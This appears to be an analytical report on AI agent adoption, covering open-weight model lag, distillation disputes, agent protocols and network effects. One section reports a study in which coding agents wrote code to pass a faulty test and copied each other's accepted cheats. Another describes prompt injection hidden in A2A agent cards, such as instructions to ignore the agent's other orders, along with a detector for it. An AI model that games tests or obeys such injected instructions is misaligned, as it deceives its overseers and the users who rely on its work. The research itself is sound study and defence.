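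But some companies may prefer to slow down if everyone else does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reliable inspection could be enough to hold an agreement together in this case, because no company would want to be the first to break it. The quick support for Amodei's September essay from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk is consistent with an assurance game, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, because companies give up little by endorsing a slowdown that has not begun. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

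An agreement can also restrain the wrong activity. If companies only postponed public releases, outside adoption would slow, but agents could keep speeding up research inside the companies. Evaluators with employee-like access could detect this, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment. But they can't inspect a developer that hasn't signed the agreement, and Axios notes that open-weight models are already spreading advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

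## Open models, distillation and copying

A developer can build a capable agent without repeating the leading developer's research by reading published papers, downloading a rival's model, training on a stronger model's answers, or hiring someone who worked on such a model. By one index, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Copying gives many more people access to agents soon after they are invented, but it could also reduce the income that pays for developing new ones.

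### How an ability spreads

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. By November, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had described training another model on its answers. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this case, citing a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

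In distillation, a "teacher" model answers questions, the developer throws out the poor answers, and a "student" model learns to produce the good ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Distillation can also spread skills specific to agents. In another Chinese project, researchers trained a smaller model to coordinate several agents on programming problems, using plans written by GPT-4o. But a student learns mainly from the questions the developer chooses to ask. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and developers still need advanced chips.

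Publishing a method shares the idea but not most of the data and practical skill needed to use it. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each token. Du calculates that it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts computation 18-fold. Other developers can adopt the design, but a published description does not guarantee that they can reproduce it. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra could not match the result of a paper it had probably seen in training.

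Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, adapt it or use it to train other models, and the developer cannot take it back. However, the weights do not include instructions for making a better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

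Open-source agent software provides the parts around the model, such as the code that runs a command and sends the result back. Users can keep the software and switch to a better model when one is released. The software can't make up for a model that loses track during a long task.

Staff who change employers know things that are not in papers, including which experiments failed. They cannot take the chips, and they are not supposed to take code or data. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Ordinary job changes leave no such public record, so it is hard to say how much they contribute.

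### Three months behind, or ten

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

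Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index, but allows for errors in the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. The average lag between January and May 2026 was four months by this test. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would raise the average to six months.

Other tests give longer lags. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a special version of Epoch AI's index, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* separates eight benchmarks with private questions from nine with public ones.

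| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, Mozilla's estimate | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

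Results on the private benchmarks suggest that tuning to public tests makes open models look better than they are. All of these comparisons also leave out closed models that companies use internally but have not released. The best model anyone can download is therefore probably more than three or four months behind the best model inside a leading company.

Open models also lag further on some kinds of work than on others. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a terminal and OpenAI's best model scored 88.8, though most such results come from the models' developers. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that graders would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek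 V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. That weakness matters for agents because they build up a long history during a long job.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026).

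A single index can be misleading, as a forecast from June shows. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on a related Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the result at the time because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost constant at just under five months.

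### When a constant lag becomes a wider gap

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind, they can fall further behind in ability. If time horizons grow exponentially, the follower's horizon as a share of the leader's is:

follower's share = 0.5^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A follower six months behind the leader has 55 per cent of the leader's horizon if horizons double every seven months, and 30 per cent if they double every three and a half months. When the leader's agent can handle 20-hour tasks, the follower's can handle 11-hour tasks in the slower case and 6-hour tasks in the faster one.

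| Lag | Horizons double every 7 months | Horizons double every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 55% |
| 4 months | 67% | 45% |
| 6 months | 55% | 30% |
| 9 months | 41% | 17% |

To stay at 55 per cent when progress doubles in speed, a follower has to halve its lag from six months to three. That is difficult if part of the lag is fixed, such as the time it takes to collect a teacher's answers, train the student and test it.

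Epoch AI's figures show that open models trailed by 8 points on average in early 2026. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the best open model had about a third of the leader's horizon. Time horizons have recently doubled every four months, so a four-month lag would give the open model half the leader's horizon, and a six-month lag about 35 per cent. This rough check therefore agrees better with Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months.

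Mozilla's calculation is more favourable to open models. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that the time horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months and those of open models every 3.9 months. The leading closed model's horizon is now 1.74 times as long as the leading open model's, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's forecast is a reason not to rely on this extrapolation, and distillation also helps a model less when it is about to overtake the model it is trained on.

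Even with the wider gap, users of open models get better agents sooner than they would have at the old pace. In the faster case, the follower's horizon also doubles every three and a half months, six months behind the leader's. The leader's advantage is in the hardest jobs, including AI research, so a leader that keeps its best agents to itself could also extend its lead beyond six months.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for cybersecurity defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly skilled model with weaker safeguards. If the lag stays at six months while AI progress speeds up, defenders will have the same time to prepare for a larger increase in attackers' abilities.

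### More builders and better tools

Cheap open models can start a reinforcing loop. More people can afford to build agents, and these builders write tools for connecting, testing and running them. Many of these tools work with any model, so they also make closed agents more useful, which attracts more builders. Agents can speed up the loop by writing some of the tools.

The first link, from open models to wider use, has the best evidence. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models grew to about a third of all tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter by late 2025. Use jumped when strong new models came out and stayed high afterwards, which suggests that customers weren't just trying them out. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025.

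By August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests that month, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Open models are probably less popular overall than they are on OpenRouter, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, while many large customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

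But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 280 trillion a week, compared with 164 trillion on all of OpenRouter in October. The paper argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

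Use of open-source agent software is harder to count because people can run it without telling anyone. Download figures are a poor substitute, since automated systems may install the same package thousands of times a day. Mozilla's survey of developers gives indirect evidence, with 79 per cent using open models, 71 per cent using closed ones and half using both. Developers who use both have a reason to write tools that work with either.

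The survey also shows where the loop is weak. Open models reached use in a finished product or service 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 per cent of developers named poor model performance as a challenge, compared with 27 per cent for infrastructure costs, 24 per cent for maintenance and 23 per cent for difficult deployment. Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software, concludes that open models mainly lack better tools. This is reasonable for maintenance and deployment, which involve a lot of programming that agents could do, but better tools can only partly reduce the cost of chips.

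An example with invented numbers illustrates how much agents' help might matter. Suppose that 10 per cent more builders produce 5 per cent more useful tools, which attract 3 per cent more builders. The loop's strength is then 0.3, and an initial 10 per cent rise in builders eventually grows to about 14 per cent. If agents make programming so much easier that the same initial rise brings 9 per cent more tools, the strength becomes 0.54 and the final rise is about 22 per cent. The evidence on use is not enough to estimate the real strength, because cheaper and more capable models would have attracted builders even without new tools.

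### Does copying discourage investment?

Copying can also set off a balancing loop, because a company that spends billions on a new model expects to earn the money back while customers have no cheaper alternative. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns a profit of $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, then $0.1 billion a month for another year. If the open model takes six months to catch up, the company earns $7.2 billion, which more than covers the development cost. If it takes three months, the company earns $4.2 billion and loses $0.8 billion overall.

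Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

There is good evidence that copying lowers the price of abilities that are no longer new. Du finds that token prices began falling faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens, although OpenAI also released a cheaper model that month. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1, 96 per cent less than OpenAI's $15 for o1. But competition has not clearly lowered the prices of the most expensive models. OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years, while DeepSeek gained a 13 per cent share, so most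 of the share OpenAI lost must have gone to other competitors.

The evidence that lower prices have reduced investment is much weaker. Forecasts of data centre spending and Anthropic's revenue both rose sharply while open models were spreading. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out, but its earlier surge might have faded anyway. These trends don't rule out the possibility that investment would have been even higher without competition from open models.

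Copying can push a leading developer to invest more. If copying makes last year's abilities cheap, the developer can charge a high price only for a better model. Customers on OpenRouter respond far more strongly to capability than to price. This incentive works as long as the developer can stay ahead long enough to recover its costs.

Developers of open models have a similar problem, because any host can sell access to their models. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output token prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list price increase for an open model. If other developers follow, closed models will face less price pressure, and fewer new builders will enter the market.

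### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and automatically switched routes when one was blocked. None of the six responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

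The American and Chinese governments both accept distillation as a technique, so the argument is about permission, deception and scale. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory recognises distillation as legitimate and useful in research. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that it was standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

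China's commerce ministry went further in a July statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry denied that Chinese companies relied on distillation and claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases. This argument is weak, because a developer can start collecting a model's answers the day the model comes out. Kimi K3 came out 95 days after a closed model reached the same score, which leaves time for a round of distillation.

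It is harder to tell how much of the narrowed gap distillation explains. In the advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and one US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

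Neither side has published a measurement that would settle this. The number of tokens taken is a poor guide, because the researchers in Shanghai needed only about 10,000 examples, and a company could collect billions of tokens and learn little from them. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers also make progress of their own. Developers voting without knowing which model wrote what ranked Kimi K3 first for web interface code. Imitation does not by itself explain how a student model beats its teacher, although Moonshot could have combined the strengths of several teachers. Du attributes most of the gap in training cost between DeepSeek-V3 ($5.4 million) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ($340 million) to DeepSeek's more efficient design. The American agencies object that DeepSeek's widely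 quoted figure of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

Chips still limit what copying can achieve. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company first tried to train it on Huawei's processors and then had to return to Nvidia's. If distillation were enough, the choice of chip would have mattered much less.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distilled abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation. Open models would then fall further behind. Raschka's figures show no sign of this so far, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. But this is weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because the companies doing it may have kept their access by switching accounts.

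The American agencies also suggest that AI companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. The errors could accumulate when an agent runs for hours on those answers.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would also cover agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work.

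The draft leaves most existing routes open. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

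The exemption protects models that people can already download, but a licence for future releases, even a simplified one, would let the government delay or stop them. This would matter well beyond China because most of the popular open models are Chinese. On Raschka's measure, if the newest Chinese models had not been available abroad in early December, the best open model outside China could have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

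## Agents that deal with other agents

An agent can become more useful, or harder to do without, because other people already use agents. Agents create demand for more agents in four ways:

- Delegation: an agent hands parts of its job to other agents.
- Shared protocols: when tools and agents connect in a standard way, each new tool works with every agent.
- Counterparts: when customers, suppliers or employers act through agents, people without one can lose out.
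- Selection: agents choose or recommend other agents, so a firm without one may miss orders.

Delegation mostly gives existing users more agents. The other three can also bring in new users and can produce a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

### Handing out parts of a job

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to update six parts of a program. The agent starts a worker agent for each part and combines the results. Seven agents have run, but there is only one customer, so counting running agents would greatly exaggerate adoption.

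*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that coding agents on the market already delegate in this way. But the companies consulted for the study in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, rarely designed systems of connected agents. None had deliberately linked agents from several business functions through a protocol. In customer service, one agent might pass a query to a specialist agent, usually in a single hand-off.

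Delegation also uses tokens for communication, and He and colleagues count these tokens separately from those in the final answer. If every worker sends an update to every other worker, six workers exchange 30 messages per round and twelve exchange 132. If each worker only receives one message from the lead agent and sends one back, the totals are 12 and 24. Delegation therefore works best for jobs that split into fairly independent parts.

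### How the protocols work

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for exchanging messages between agents and small programs called servers, which connect the agents to tools and data. According to *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of projects that build or use these servers, a server can offer tools that perform actions, resources that provide data, and prompts that supply reusable instructions. For example, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes an official server for the 3D modelling program Blender that lets an agent explore a scene or suggest clearer names for the objects in it.

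Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 agents to 50 tools would take 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and tool needs only one connection to the protocol, for a total of 60. An eleventh agent can then use all 50 tools as soon as it is connected, and all the agents can use a new tool as soon as it is added.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make the same argument about companies that buy work from many specialised agents. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 possible pairs, but a shared protocol needs only 100 connections. They expect this to favour small, specialised firms, and they run a company in the field themselves. The advantage lasts only if the effort of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of agents involved. Three agents produce three results to check and three pairs that might conflict, while ten agents produce ten results and 45 pairs.

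The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects an agent to other agents whose internal workings it cannot see. Rijo (2026) describes the exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. An agent first fetches the other's "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and how to log in. It then sends a message, and the other agent either replies at once or opens a task. A task can pause until the first agent supplies more information or permission, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. For example, a travel-booking agent could book a room through a hotel's agent, which might pause the task to ask for payment details.

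*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists two further protocols, one for exchanging text, images and other media, and one for finding agents without a central directory. MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic co-founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). Shared ownership makes it safer for a company to build on a protocol that a competitor invented.

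### Adoption of MCP and A2A

MCP's software kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems can inflate download counts, so tool calls are a better measure of use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August. The increase may partly reflect a low starting point, and the figure covers only one company.

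Agents also help to build the tools that other agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public MCP tools and found that the share of new servers built with AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. This is the clearest sign so far of agents making other agents more useful. But programmers were using agents for more of their code in general, and might have built many of these servers without them. Servers for software development also accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, so the new tools may do little for agents in other kinds of work.

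A2A has wide support but little visible use on the open web. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back it and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 agent cards, about one per 116,000 domains. They could not count private cards, which companies can share directly with their partners.

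Companies can also use A2A internally. When the cloud data company Eon had to move three specialist agents out of its assistant's main program, it used A2A instead of writing a separate interface for each. Eon's engineers report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that they would choose A2A again. However, the protocol did not pass on who had asked a question, or enough information about the sources for a second person to check the answer.

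### Agents that choose agents

An agent that needs help can read several agent cards and pick another agent without human review. If many customers bought this way, a firm would need an agent and a card to be considered, and each new card would give buyers' agents more options. There are only 310 public cards, so few firms probably depend on orders from agents yet.

The choosing agent relies on text the seller wrote. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten ways to abuse this, from unsupported claims such as "industry-leading" to instructions to ignore the agent's other orders. They also built a checker that uses a language model to inspect cards. In tests on real cards with attacks inserted, the best model caught 97 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless cards.

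Even this error rate could exclude many honest firms. If 10 out of 1,000 cards were malicious, the checker would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 17 harmless ones. Detection also varied by model, with nine models catching between 26 and 92 per cent of attacks on a set of artificial cards.

### When the other side has an agent

People may need an agent because the people or companies they deal with have one, much as they may when their competitors have one. Suppose job seekers use agents to send ten times as many applications for the same number of jobs. Employers then need agents to sort them, and applicants who still write by hand have about a tenth of their earlier chance with each application. A company's customer service agent can also continue a dispute for hours at almost no cost, while a customer without an agent may give up. Reid and colleagues report that consumers are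 beginning to use agents to deal with companies' customer services.

The best evidence on agents that deal with other agents comes from negotiation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. Each buyer had a budget, and each seller knew an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers then compared three weaker models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

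| Buyer | Seller | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 1 to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 7 to 14% lower |

Weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, and because their costs were the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. If a product costs $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5 per cent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

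The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact percentages. The average sale was about $1.4 million because the products included property, so a few expensive homes probably strongly affected the averages. The models are now old, and the deals were simulated. Both sides always had an agent, so the experiment measured the cost of having a weaker agent, not of having none.

Some weaker models were also risky to use. Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for the newer GPT and DeepSeek models. Some buyer agents revealed their budgets and then paid more than the list price.

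*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, found that more capable models reached more efficient deals. Efficiency was 91.0 per cent for the basic models, 96.4 per cent for mid-tier ones and 98.9 per cent for the best. A more efficient deal can leave both sides better off, rather than just giving one side a larger share. A company could therefore want its suppliers to have good agents too.

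### Could winners buy ever better agents?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the negotiation results, arguing that wealthier users could afford better agents, more computing power and better information, and so win still better deals. Agents could also negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages could add up to an "ever-increasing digital divide".

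Zhu and colleagues tested only the first part of this argument, that a stronger agent gets better terms. They did not test whether the winners spend their gains on better agents, or whether those agents then increase the advantage. The supply chain study gives a reason for doubt, because using more computing power to reason shortened negotiations but did not significantly change the buyer's share.

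The loop could stop when no better agent is on sale. In an invented example, a household that spends $20,000 a year through a weak agent loses $400 if it pays 2 per cent too much, so a better agent would be worth buying at $240 a year. If that agent is the best on sale, the household cannot spend the remaining $160 on a better one. If sellers use the same model, the household also has no advantage over them.

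Large firms have more to gain because they can spread the cost of an agent over more deals. A merchant with $10 million in sales would lose $950,000 a year to a 9.5 per cent price gap, so it could spend much of that amount on an agent trained for its own market. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) also describes how a dominant firm's data can improve its agents, which attract more users, who produce more data. It adds that the advantage could shift to start-ups if they could afford powerful agents to do work that once required a large staff.

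*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, a solution is unlikely to come easily, but agents could also reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

### A simple model of the network effect

Suppose that people's own benefit from an agent, whatever anyone else does, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Using an agent costs 0.8 in money, effort and risk. Each user also gains b times the share of people who already use agents, so a person adopts if

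own benefit + b × share using agents > 0.8

Without a network effect, b is 0, and people adopt an agent only if their own benefit is above 0.8, which is true of 20 per cent of them. If b is 0.5, these first users add 0.1 to the benefit of having an agent. People whose own benefit is above 0.7 now adopt, which raises the share of people with an agent to 30 per cent. This raises the benefit again, and adoption eventually settles at 40 per cent.

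| b | First round | Second round | Fifth round | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 35% | 61% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38% | 82% | 100% |

The final share is 0.2 ÷ (1 − b), capped at 100 per cent. Here b is the strength of the loop, meaning that each extra percentage point of users leads to b more points in the next round. Everyone adopts if b is at least 0.8, even if it is below 1.

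A price cut also raises adoption more when the network effect is stronger. If the cost falls from 0.8 to 0.7, adoption rises from 20 to 30 per cent when b is 0, from 40 to 60 per cent when b is 0.5, and from 80 to 100 per cent when b is 0.75.

In these examples, some people adopt agents even if nobody else does. If the cost is higher, there can be a tipping point, a share of users above which adoption grows by itself and below which it collapses. Suppose the cost is 1.1 and b is 1.5. Nobody wants to be the first user, because nobody's own benefit is above 1. If 10 per cent of people have an agent, only 5 per cent find it worth keeping, and use falls to zero. If 30 per cent have one, 35 per cent want one, and adoption rises to 100 per cent. The tipping point is 20 per cent. A large buyer that temporarily required its suppliers to use agents could therefore change a market permanently by pushing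 use above the tipping point.

The model describes whether people adopt agents, but not whether adopting them makes people better off. In the job application example, an agent is worth having because other applicants have one, and everyone could end up paying for an agent even if there are no more jobs than before.

Growth in MCP downloads is not a measure of b, because agents also became better and cheaper. To measure b, researchers could give agents to randomly chosen trading partners of many firms. If giving agents to another 10% of a firm's partners made the firm 5 percentage points more likely to adopt them, b would be about 0.5. Comparing firms without randomization would overstate b, because firms that trade with each other often adopt for the same reasons. MCP-Eco's records, which link servers to the projects that use them, could help to test the narrower question of whether new servers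 attract new projects.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pass on bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. Vaid decided how many agents to run, so the experiments measure the spread of behaviour but not of adoption.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which broke its instructions.

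When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of each other's programs. Among those who saw a cheat that the automatic test had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

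In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Approval also affected copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

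Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Restarting agents between jobs might therefore reduce this carry-over.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating occurs in companies. But they suggest that agreement between agents is weak evidence of good work if the agents could see each other's answers. A company might need independent tests or human reviewers, which would reduce the savings from delegation.

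### Crowding and lost trust

More tools and agents can also interfere with each other. Descriptions of MCP tools once took up 44,000 tokens, or 22 per cent, of a 200,000-token context window in Claude Code, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which left less room for the task. Claude Code later added a way to search for tools, so it no longer has to load every description at the start.

Heavy traffic can overload servers too. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed the protocol so that each request contains everything needed to process it, which lets any free server handle it. Services built for people may be harder to adapt. Stein warns that agents could flood government websites or emergency phone lines, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. Tomašev and colleagues compare fast trading between agents to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to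 have caused a sudden fall in share prices.

If people lost trust in agents, they would spend more time checking them or stop using them for important deals. Suppose extra checks raise the model's cost from 0.8 to 0.85. Without a network effect, adoption falls from 20 to 15 per cent. If b is 0.75, it falls from 80 to 60 per cent, because each person who stops using an agent makes agents less useful to everyone else.

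Better safeguards could prevent some of this loss. Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the program is accepted. Timing matters because 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the system had already accepted the cheat.

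## How far agents have spread and what holds them back

Surveys in 2026 found that a quarter of American businesses and about half of American employees used AI, and that nine in ten professional software developers used coding agents every week. These figures can all be right because they count different things. Together they suggest that agents can do much more work than people give them.

### A quarter of businesses, half of workers

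Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results, 25.0 per cent said yes and 28.2 per cent expected to be using it within six months. The share was above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, but overall adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

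Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that switching to a broader question immediately raised the result from about 10 to 17 per cent, because firms could now count marketing, administration and finance. The new wording therefore accounts for almost half of the rise from 10 per cent in late 2025 to 25 per cent today.

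The adoption rate also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms used AI, but 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes much of this gap to firm size. If every firm with at least 250 employees used AI and no smaller firm did, only 0.9 per cent of firms would use it, but they would employ 56 per cent of workers.

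Survey estimates of how many workers use AI depend on how often someone has to use it to count as a user. In August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44 per cent in technology companies but between 8 and 17 per cent in seven of the ten industries.

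In another survey, economists ask employed adults, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 per cent said yes in May 2026, but that generative AI accounted for only 6.3 per cent of all working hours. If users work average hours, they use AI for about 14 per cent of their working time, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

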